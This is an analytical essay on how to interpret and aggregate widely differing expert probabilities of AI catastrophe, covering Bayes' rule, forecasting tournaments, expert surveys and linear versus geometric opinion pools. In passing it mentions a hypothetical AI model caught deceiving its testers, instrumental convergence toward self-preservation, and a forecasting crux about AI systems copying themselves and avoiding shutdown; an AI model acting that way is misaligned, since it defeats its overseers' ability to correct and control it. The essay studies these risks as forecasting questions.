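# Aggregating expert judgments on AI catastrophe when experts hold very different priors

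## What is lost when an expert gives one probability of AI catastrophe?

Survey organisers, journalists and policymakers often ask AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The answer is known in the field as p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and it varies enormously between experts. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta and a Turing Award winner, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats LeCun's probability as effectively zero.

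A regulator who has to act on both opinions will want to combine them, and statisticians have devised many rules for doing so. But nobody can tell from the numbers alone why Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree. They may have had different priors before looking at any evidence about AI, they may have shared a prior but read the evidence differently, or they may have different events in mind. The regulator's next step should depend on which of these is true.

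### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking a stated body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterward. The headline probability, the single all-things-considered figure that surveys usually ask for, is a posterior.

The arithmetic that connects priors to posteriors is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1:4. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything where it was. Bayes' rule then says:

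posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American death figures as an example. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the prior odds of death for one picked at random are 2.4 to 272.6, or roughly 1:114. Some 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who lived, so learning that the person is in that age group gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. The posterior odds are about 10:114, a probability of roughly 8%. A direct count of deaths in that age group gives the same answer.

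The calculation has the same structure for an AI catastrophe, but every number in it is somebody's judgment, whereas the numbers in that example all come from a census or a death register. When the rule compares two hypotheses, the likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Everything else a person believes about the matter is part of the prior. A prior need not be arbitrary, because it can include a good deal of knowledge, such as whether the hypothesis offers a reasonable causal mechanism.

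### Two experts who agree about the evidence

Suppose two experts start with different probabilities of AI catastrophe: 0.1% for expert A (odds of 1:999) and 20% for expert B (odds of 1:4). Both read the same new research, and both judge its findings four times as likely in a world where a catastrophe is coming as in one where it isn't. A's odds rise to 4:999, a probability of 0.4%, and B's rise to 4:4, a probability of 50%.

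A and B agree on what the research means, yet they report 0.4% and 50%. The whole of the remaining gap comes from their priors. Evidence that both interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so B's odds were 250 times A's before the research came out and still are. Someone who surveyed them before and after would think the research had increased their disagreement, because the gap between their answers grew from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

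A reader of the survey sees only 0.4% and 50%, and would have to work backwards to find how each expert got there. For each expert, Bayes' rule gives one equation with two unknowns, the prior and the strength of the evidence, so many combinations of the two fit the reported probability.

| What happened | Expert who reports 0.4% | Expert who reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors, same reading of the evidence | prior 0.1%, likelihood ratio 4 | prior 20%, likelihood ratio 4 |
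| Same low prior, different readings | prior 0.1%, likelihood ratio 4 | prior 0.1%, likelihood ratio 999 |
| Same high prior, different readings | prior 20%, likelihood ratio about 1/62 | prior 20%, likelihood ratio 4 |

These histories call for different responses. If the experts have different priors but interpret the evidence the same way, discussing the evidence again won't resolve their disagreement, and they should debate their priors instead. If both began at 0.1% and one has since seen evidence that raises the odds by a factor of 999, everyone else should ask to see that evidence at once.

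Two experts can give the same probability even though they read the evidence in opposite ways. Both might say 5%, but one started at 0.1% and found the evidence alarming (a likelihood ratio of about 53), while the other started at 50% and found it reassuring (a ratio of 1/19). A blog post called *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* gives an everyday example. Suppose you think Jack is brilliant and a friend rates him a little lower. That same rating should lower your opinion of Jack if the friend knows him well, but raise it if the friend has seen very little of him, all of it impressive, and is holding back only because most people are not brilliant.

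### Four sources of a gap

Two experts can give different probabilities because they have different priors or evidence, interpret the same evidence differently, or mean different things by "catastrophe". Real disagreements probably have several of these causes.

Experts can have very different priors. One might start from the thought that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and another from the thought that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one. Such judgments are often too vague to justify an exact probability, and the *Inductive Logic* entry recommends using a range instead.

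Experts can also differ because some have met evidence or arguments that others have not. The mathematician Gowers (2026) describes his own experience of this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, and he admits that until recently his reasons for not worrying were the first arguments that come to mind, which already had well-known replies. A new argument can change people's views much as a new fact would, although strictly speaking an argument is not an observation. This is because Bayes' rule assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every argument, and real people have not.

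Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that Gowers's position was common. The respondents who worried least about catastrophic risk also knew the fewest concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In Field's breakdown by concept, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit that breakdown.) Unfamiliarity with these concepts may explain the lower concern, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship. The most concerned respondents knew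 slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so both groups may lack relevant knowledge.

Two people can also know the same facts and weigh them differently. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used hundreds of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to look for where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They had an ensemble of language models break each speaker's case into premises, pair optimists with pessimists, and label each disagreement by type. In one pair, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure.

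LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about what the same history shows. LeCun points out that every past technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and takes this as a reason for confidence. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second chance. LeCun thus treats the record of countermeasures as evidence against catastrophe, while Yampolskiy would give it a likelihood ratio close to 1, because humanity would have that record whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

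The pattern holds across the podcast's debate on existential risk. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises, but only 19% of the underlying clashes concerned them. Another 40% of the clashes concerned beliefs about causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. These figures count against the idea that one camp simply has its facts wrong, but they don't separate priors from likelihood ratios. A transcript rarely shows whether a speaker started with a belief such as "misbehaving AI systems will be easy to contain" or concluded it from watching AI develop.

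Experts who interpret the same evidence differently can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI laboratory announces that it has caught one of its models deceiving its testers. B thinks this news is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and moves from 20% to 43%. A thinks that catching the model shows oversight at work, considers the news half as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, and drops from 0.1% to 0.05%. Both updates follow the rules of probability. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring two ideally rational people into agreement, and can leave them further apart.

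People also use p(doom) to refer to different outcomes. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This has caused confusion about an answer given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Asked for a p(doom) at a public event, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The phrase could cover many outcomes, and he gave no date. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated his answer as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It then compared that figure with an expert estimate of 2% by 2050 for a different event, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Part of the gap between 25% and 2% may reflect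 real disagreement about AI, but some of it surely comes from the difference between the questions, and nobody can say how much.

Estimates with different deadlines are also hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An expert who says 10% for the whole of the future is making a much weaker claim. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of such figures, cautions readers against comparing them directly. The estimates differ in deadline and definition, and only some are conditional on particular developments.

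### The proposal, and why this event is hard

One proposal is to ask each expert for two numbers instead of one. The organisers would name a body of evidence, and each expert would give a prior that leaves it out and a likelihood ratio for it. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio recovers the headline probability, so in principle the organisers lose nothing by asking. A would answer 0.1% and 4, and B would answer 20% and 4, so a reader could see that they agree on the evidence and differ only in their priors. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* recommends something similar for ordinary conversation, but warns that people should combine their ratios only when their evidence is independent. AI experts who have all read the same papers will seldom meet that condition.

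Even if it works perfectly, the proposal deals with only some of the four sources. It separates differences in priors from differences in how people read the named evidence. Anything an expert knows beyond that evidence ends up in the prior, so an expert with private information about a laboratory's models would look like someone with an unusual starting point. The split also depends on which evidence the organisers name. If they add last year's research, the same expert should report a different prior, even with no change of opinion. Two numbers are no better than one if the experts have different catastrophes in mind, so either format needs a definition and a deadline. It is also unclear whether experts can produce the two numbers without working backwards from an overall probability they already hold.

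In many fields none of this would matter much, because evidence would eventually settle the argument. *Essays on Learning and Induction* sets out the standard result that if two people update by Bayes' rule and their priors assign probability zero to the same events, both can be certain that their posteriors will merge as shared information accumulates, so that their priors "wash out". Eight independent findings, each with an agreed likelihood ratio of 4, would carry A to 98.5% and B past 99.9%. A weather forecaster gets a new result every day, but AI catastrophe has no past cases from which to work out a frequency, and experts dispute the likelihood ratio of the evidence that exists, as LeCun and Yampolskiy show. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called a 10% chance "not unreasonable" and added that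 "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

The forecasts also have long horizons and may never be scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Nobody would be left to record literal extinction, so experience can count against B but never confirm B's forecast. Even survival would be weak evidence. Suppose that A's 0.4% and B's 50% both refer to extinction by 2050, and that humanity survives to that date. A gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and B gave it 50%, so after more than twenty years of waiting, the evidence would favour A over B by a factor of only about two.

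## How far apart are the experts, and do their priors explain it?

Experts A and B are invented, but real forecasters differ by similar factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked these experts, members of the public and superforecasters about catastrophe. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

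The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as an event directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, today over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute repeated these figures in September 2026, when it launched a panel of language models to answer much the same question.

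This panel, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), consists of the four highest-scoring eligible models on a general index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. The institute takes their unweighted median, which on 10 September was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, which puts Opus 5 at least 3 percentage points below every other model.

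The experts' and models' forecasts are nearly the same for 2030, but the models' are three times as high for 2050. The institute argues for taking the models' forecasts seriously because one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but success on questions with known answers may not carry over to this question. The models were also trained on human-written text, quite possibly including the experts' own forecasts. Their higher figures are therefore weak evidence that the experts are too optimistic.

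Experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts for smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. In their written reasons, the forecasters disagreed about how likely a disaster was to grow until it killed a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. At least part of the disagreement is therefore about how likely serious harm is to escalate to mass death.

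A median doesn't show how far apart individual answers are, which a regulator would want to know. The median is 2% if everyone on a panel answers 2%, but it is also 2% if two-fifths answer zero, a fifth answer 2% and two-fifths answer 30%.

Two other recent surveys of AI researchers measured attitudes. Neither yields a headline probability of catastrophe, so neither can settle how far apart researchers are on the risk itself. In March, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers did not centre on existential threat. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,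 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two results are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation, put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and want development to slow down.

### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out whether argument would close the gap. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, biological pathogens and other causes, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants made, discussed and revised their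 forecasts until 31 October.

Paying people for accuracy is hard when the answer won't be known until 2100, especially if one possible outcome is that nobody survives to be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) addressed this problem before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For questions that nobody can check, they proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If you believe the others are careful and well informed, your best guess at their answer should be close to your best guess at the truth.

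The tournament tested a version of this idea. It offered bonuses to participants who predicted other participants' forecasts well and wrote persuasive rationales, meaning explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each side had a financial reason to understand the other and try to persuade it.

Hadshar and the institute report that the AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The corresponding odds are about 1:32 and 1:262, which differ by a factor of eight. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war.

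After four months of discussion, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The abstract of the full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), reports "minimal convergence".

Different priors would explain this. As with A and B, if both groups read the evidence alike, discussing it would leave the ratio between their odds unchanged. Two other results from the tournament fit this explanation. The forecasters most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they did not expect very different near futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term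 questions.

People who gave a high probability to catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities to catastrophe from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Different readings of the evidence about AI can't easily explain this correlation, because a paper on deceptive language models, for example, has little bearing on nuclear war. A general belief that civilisation is fragile could explain it, and that belief would be part of a forecaster's prior about AI. Another possible explanation is that some people write down larger numbers than others whenever the question is about disaster.

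Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Taken literally, those answers mean that no evidence could change their minds, because prior odds of zero stay at zero under any finite likelihood ratio. Most of the seven probably meant "too small to bother with" and would have raised their estimates if something alarming had happened, so a reported probability can reveal little about a person's willingness to learn.

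The tournament was also a flawed test of persuasion, since people who barely talk to each other will fail to converge whatever their priors are. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who discussed the result afterwards on a forum said they had exchanged written comments slowly, mostly under anonymous usernames. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting for feedback, often for more than a week, until the question was no longer fresh in their mind. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

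### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with some of these faults in a smaller adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

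They forecast "existential catastrophe", which covered extinction and collapse with no recovery. The institute defined such a collapse as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. The medians on this and other questions were as follows.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
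| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. The arguments explain only part of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also picked people with extreme views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again.

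If the two groups had differed only in their priors, the arguments and news of those eight weeks should have multiplied both groups' odds by the same factor. Instead, the sceptics' odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, while the concerned group's odds fell to about three-quarters of their starting value. These are small changes in the medians of small groups, so they are only weak evidence that the groups interpreted the same material differently.

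Lack of engagement is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because by the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, tells interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that there is no sign 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours did not. He acknowledges that critics can always say participants should have tried harder.

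#### What the two groups expected to learn by 2030

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, which the project defined as questions that would be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. If the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things in the 2020s, the answer to a good crux would eventually bring their forecasts together.

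The best crux they found was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes.

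Different priors alone could produce a figure of 5%, so it need not mean that the groups were talking past each other. Karger gives enough detail about the sceptics to work out their likelihood ratio. They thought METR had roughly a 1% chance of reaching such a conclusion, and they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it did. That tenfold rise in the odds implies that they gave the finding a probability of about 10% in a world heading for catastrophe and about 1% in a world that isn't.

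Suppose a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and agrees with the sceptics about both of those probabilities. If METR reports the finding, the concerned forecaster would rise to 77%. If 2030 arrives without it, the concerned forecaster would fall to about 23% and the sceptic would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%. The sceptic is 99% sure that METR won't report the finding, and so would expect the gap between them to shrink from 24.9 points to about 23.7. That is a reduction of 5%, even though the two agree completely about what the evidence would mean.

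The match with the institute's figure is partly luck, because the institute used a different pair and its own measure. The calculation shows why we can't use a weak crux to tell whether a disagreement comes from priors or from readings of the evidence. The institute also notes that if a single question were likely to bring two people's views together, they would probably disagree less already.

Other parts of the project suggest that the groups read evidence differently. The concerned group cared most about questions on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Priors alone can't easily explain this systematic difference in subject matter, but it doesn't prove that the groups read evidence differently, because two people with the same likelihoods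 can still rank questions differently if their priors are far apart.

#### What remained

Surprisingly, the groups nearly agree on some of the questions in the table. Both expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and both put a substantial probability on something going badly wrong within a thousand years. The gap between their odds falls from a factor of about 200 for existential catastrophe by 2100 to 1.6 for the thousand-year question. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group placed most of its risk in this century, while the sceptics spread theirs over the millennium.

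Some of that agreement arises because the question changed. The thousand-year list included cases in which AI halves the human population or average human well-being falls below 4 on a 10-point scale, and neither would count as an existential catastrophe. A longer period and a broader event both raise the probability, and we can't tell from these medians how much each contributed. Karger also suspects that the agreement about powerful AI is partly verbal, since the sceptics may picture something much less transformative when they read the same definition. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

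The institute found that different starting assumptions, which are part of each group's prior, lay behind the difference in timing. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

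The groups also disagreed on more specific questions: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Evidence bears on all of these, so a survey that asked participants for their priors before seeing, for example, any research on AI goals might find the two groups closer together or further apart than they were in 2023. The project did not separate what participants believed at the outset from what they concluded later.

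Some participants did not see the gap as a practical problem. Many sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high.

### Selection and wording

The institute chose its 2023 participants because they disagreed. Referrals for the concerned experts came from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work, and from the wider effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement in which many members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Because of this selection, the 250-fold gap between the two groups is not an estimate of how far apart experts are in general.

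The 2022 tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, but signing up was unusual for an expert. One reader of the results suggested that experts who agree to debate existential risk with strangers for four months may be unusually open to strange ideas. That openness could raise the experts' median without any difference in expertise.

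A comparison with LEAP suggests how much the choice of panel matters. In 2022 the tournament's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%. In 2026 the LEAP experts answered a very similar question, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, and their median was 10%, close to the 9% that superforecasters gave in 2022. AI advanced enormously in those four years, and it would be odd if that progress had halved experts' estimates of catastrophe. A different mix of experts is a likelier reason, but the comparison is loose because the tournament's experts worked on several kinds of risk, while LEAP's work on or around AI.

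Selection and priors are less at odds as explanations than they seem. Selection can explain why one group's median is high and another's is low, but not why the individuals in those groups disagree. The concerned experts may well have joined the effective altruism community because they already had a high prior. Because of selection, though, a difference in priors between these two groups doesn't show that experts and superforecasters in general have different priors.

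How organisers ask for a probability can matter more than whom they ask. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people the probabilities of ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

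That is a drop by a factor of 750,000, far more than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned experts. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. People asked for a percentage tend to answer between 1 and 99, and the follow-up median was just beyond the example about the newborn president. The two surveys differed in both answer format and examples, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. Commenters on the results disagreed about the cause.

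An effect this large makes it doubtful that most respondents had a definite probability in mind, and it undermines any attempt to infer a prior from their answers. Suppose a respondent thinks the evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by 4. Removing that factor from the 5% answer gives a prior of about 1.3%, while removing it from the answer of 1 in 15 million gives 1 in 60 million. Both calculations are correct, but at most one of these priors can be what the respondent believed.

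It is less clear whether experts are anywhere near as suggestible. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect in the tournament because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A reader replied that the effect was six orders of magnitude, so even if it were a thousand times weaker among experts, it could still change their answers by a factor of several hundred. Karger says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events.

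Both groups in the tournament faced the same wording, so anchoring can explain the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other, which is quite possible. A superforecaster may readily write 0.38% where an expert with the same vague feeling of "unlikely" writes 3%. That eightfold difference is small by the standards of the public survey. Anchoring explains the 2023 gap less convincingly, because people had weeks to think about the difference between 0.1% and 25% and to hear from opponents who found their number absurd.

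Differences in definition explain less of these two results than of the public p(doom) figures, because the organisers gave everyone the same written definitions. But the definitions differ between studies, which makes their results hard to compare. The tournament's 3% is for extinction, the concerned group's 20% also includes a permanent collapse, and LEAP's 5% is for an event that at least some of humanity would very probably survive. One commenter on the 2023 project thought human extinction from AI about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. Someone with that view could give two answers a factor of five apart without changing their prior or seeing new evidence.

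### Distrust of the other side's reasoning

The remaining alternative explanation, that the two groups give different weight to theoretical arguments, is the hardest to tell apart from a difference in priors. In the 2023 project, the concerned group was willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. The sceptics usually found the theoretical case for AI risk unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. They could fully understand an argument, repeat it to the other side's satisfaction, and still not change their minds.

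This attitude is consistent with Bayes' rule. If clever people would come up with a persuasive argument for catastrophe whether or not one was coming, the argument's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same applies to other people's opinions. If a sceptic learns that 11 thoughtful experts put the risk at 25%, that is evidence about the risk only if those experts would have given a different estimate in a safer world.

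For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had come to light. Participants were therefore ready to treat a shift among people whose reasoning they respected as strong evidence, but eight weeks of contact with the other group's firmly held views had much less effect on them.

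In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the tournament's outcome is easier to explain if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed than if they were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. On this account, participants felt freer to seek confirmation on questions that would be resolved too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

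The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecasters were doing something other than careful updating. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will be manageable until it far surpasses humans, and unmanageable after that, would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The forecasters' overestimate of how much other people worry is better evidence. But they could have overestimated this because they spend their time among people who share the worry, and that would be a mistake about other people rather than about AI.

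Distrust and different priors can produce the same survey results. The tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% could come from two groups whose priors already differed by a factor of eight in odds and who interpreted all later evidence the same way. They could also come from two groups who shared a prior of 0.38%, if the superforecasters gave the theoretical case for AI risk a likelihood ratio of 1 and the experts gave it a ratio of 8.

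The final medians of the 2023 project, 0.12% and 20%, are harder to explain by distrust of theoretical arguments alone, because the concerned group would have to believe that the whole case multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 200. Three independent arguments that each multiply the odds by six would be enough, however. If priors cause the gap, the groups should argue about whether slow change or the fate of less intelligent species is the better guide to AI, but if distrust causes it, they would do better to check how often long theoretical arguments have led to correct predictions in other fields.

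## What does averaging the probabilities do?

A regulator who has to make a decision can't wait for the experts to settle whether their disagreement comes from priors or distrust. The usual approach is to combine their probabilities into one using a rule called an opinion pool. Researchers have studied two of these rules far more than any others, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

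The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is the ordinary average.

The geometric pool multiplies instead of adding. For a yes-or-no event it is the weighted geometric mean of the odds:

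pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

For two experts with equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of the product of their odds. A comment on the blog post *Aggregating forecasts* explains why odds are used. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 89%, but the geometric mean of their probabilities for no rain (20% and 1%) is 4.5%, and the two don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them so that they do gives 95% and 5%, which is what the odds give directly. With more than two outcomes, the same method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales.

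The third common rule is the median, which LEAP, AIRO and the 2022 tournament all reported. It is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers.

When expert A puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and expert B puts it at 20%, the linear pool is about 10%. The geometric pool multiplies their odds of 1:999 and 1:4 to get 1:3,996, then takes the square root, which is about 1:63, or a probability of about 1.6%. With only two experts, the median equals the linear pool.

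Now add expert C, who says 1%. The table shows what happens to the three rules as A or B becomes more extreme.

| A, C and B | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 4.3% | 1% |
| one in a billion, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.014% | 1% |
| zero, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | zero | 1% |

The median stays at 1% throughout. Using it protects a survey from a single wild or careless answer, but it also means that B's move from 20% to 90% has no effect on the result.

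### The rule can matter more than the experts

The choice of rule makes little difference when the answers are all in the middle of the scale. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses the example of a meteorologist whose models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The linear pool is 35% and the geometric pool is 31%, and a governor would probably respond the same way to either.

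Forecasts about AI vary more. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published the geometric pool, 9.7%. The median of the same answers is 13%, and the linear pool is 17.3%.

The gap is even wider with A and B. Suppose the regulator replaces A with an expert who says 1%, ten times A's estimate. The linear pool barely moves, from 10% to 10.5%, while the geometric pool triples, from 1.6% to 4.8%. But keeping A and switching rules changes the answer by a factor of more than six. Real forecasts show a similar gap. The final medians of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, give 10% by the linear pool and 1.7% by the geometric pool.

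This happens because the linear pool depends on differences between probabilities, while the geometric pool depends on ratios between odds. Changing an answer from 0.1% to 1% barely moves the linear pool, so when a panel is divided, the linear pool is roughly the highest answers multiplied by the share of people who gave them. The same change moves the geometric pool about as much as a change from 1% to 10%, so answers close to zero lower it a lot.

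Samotsvety's question about an alien invasion is an extreme case. Three forecasters gave one in a thousand, one in a million and one in 400 million, and the geometric pool was about one in 700,000. Without the smallest answer, it would have been about one in 32,000. The linear pool of all three is one in 3,000. Nobody is likely to have evidence about aliens that distinguishes one in 100 million from one in 400 million, but the geometric pool depends on that difference.

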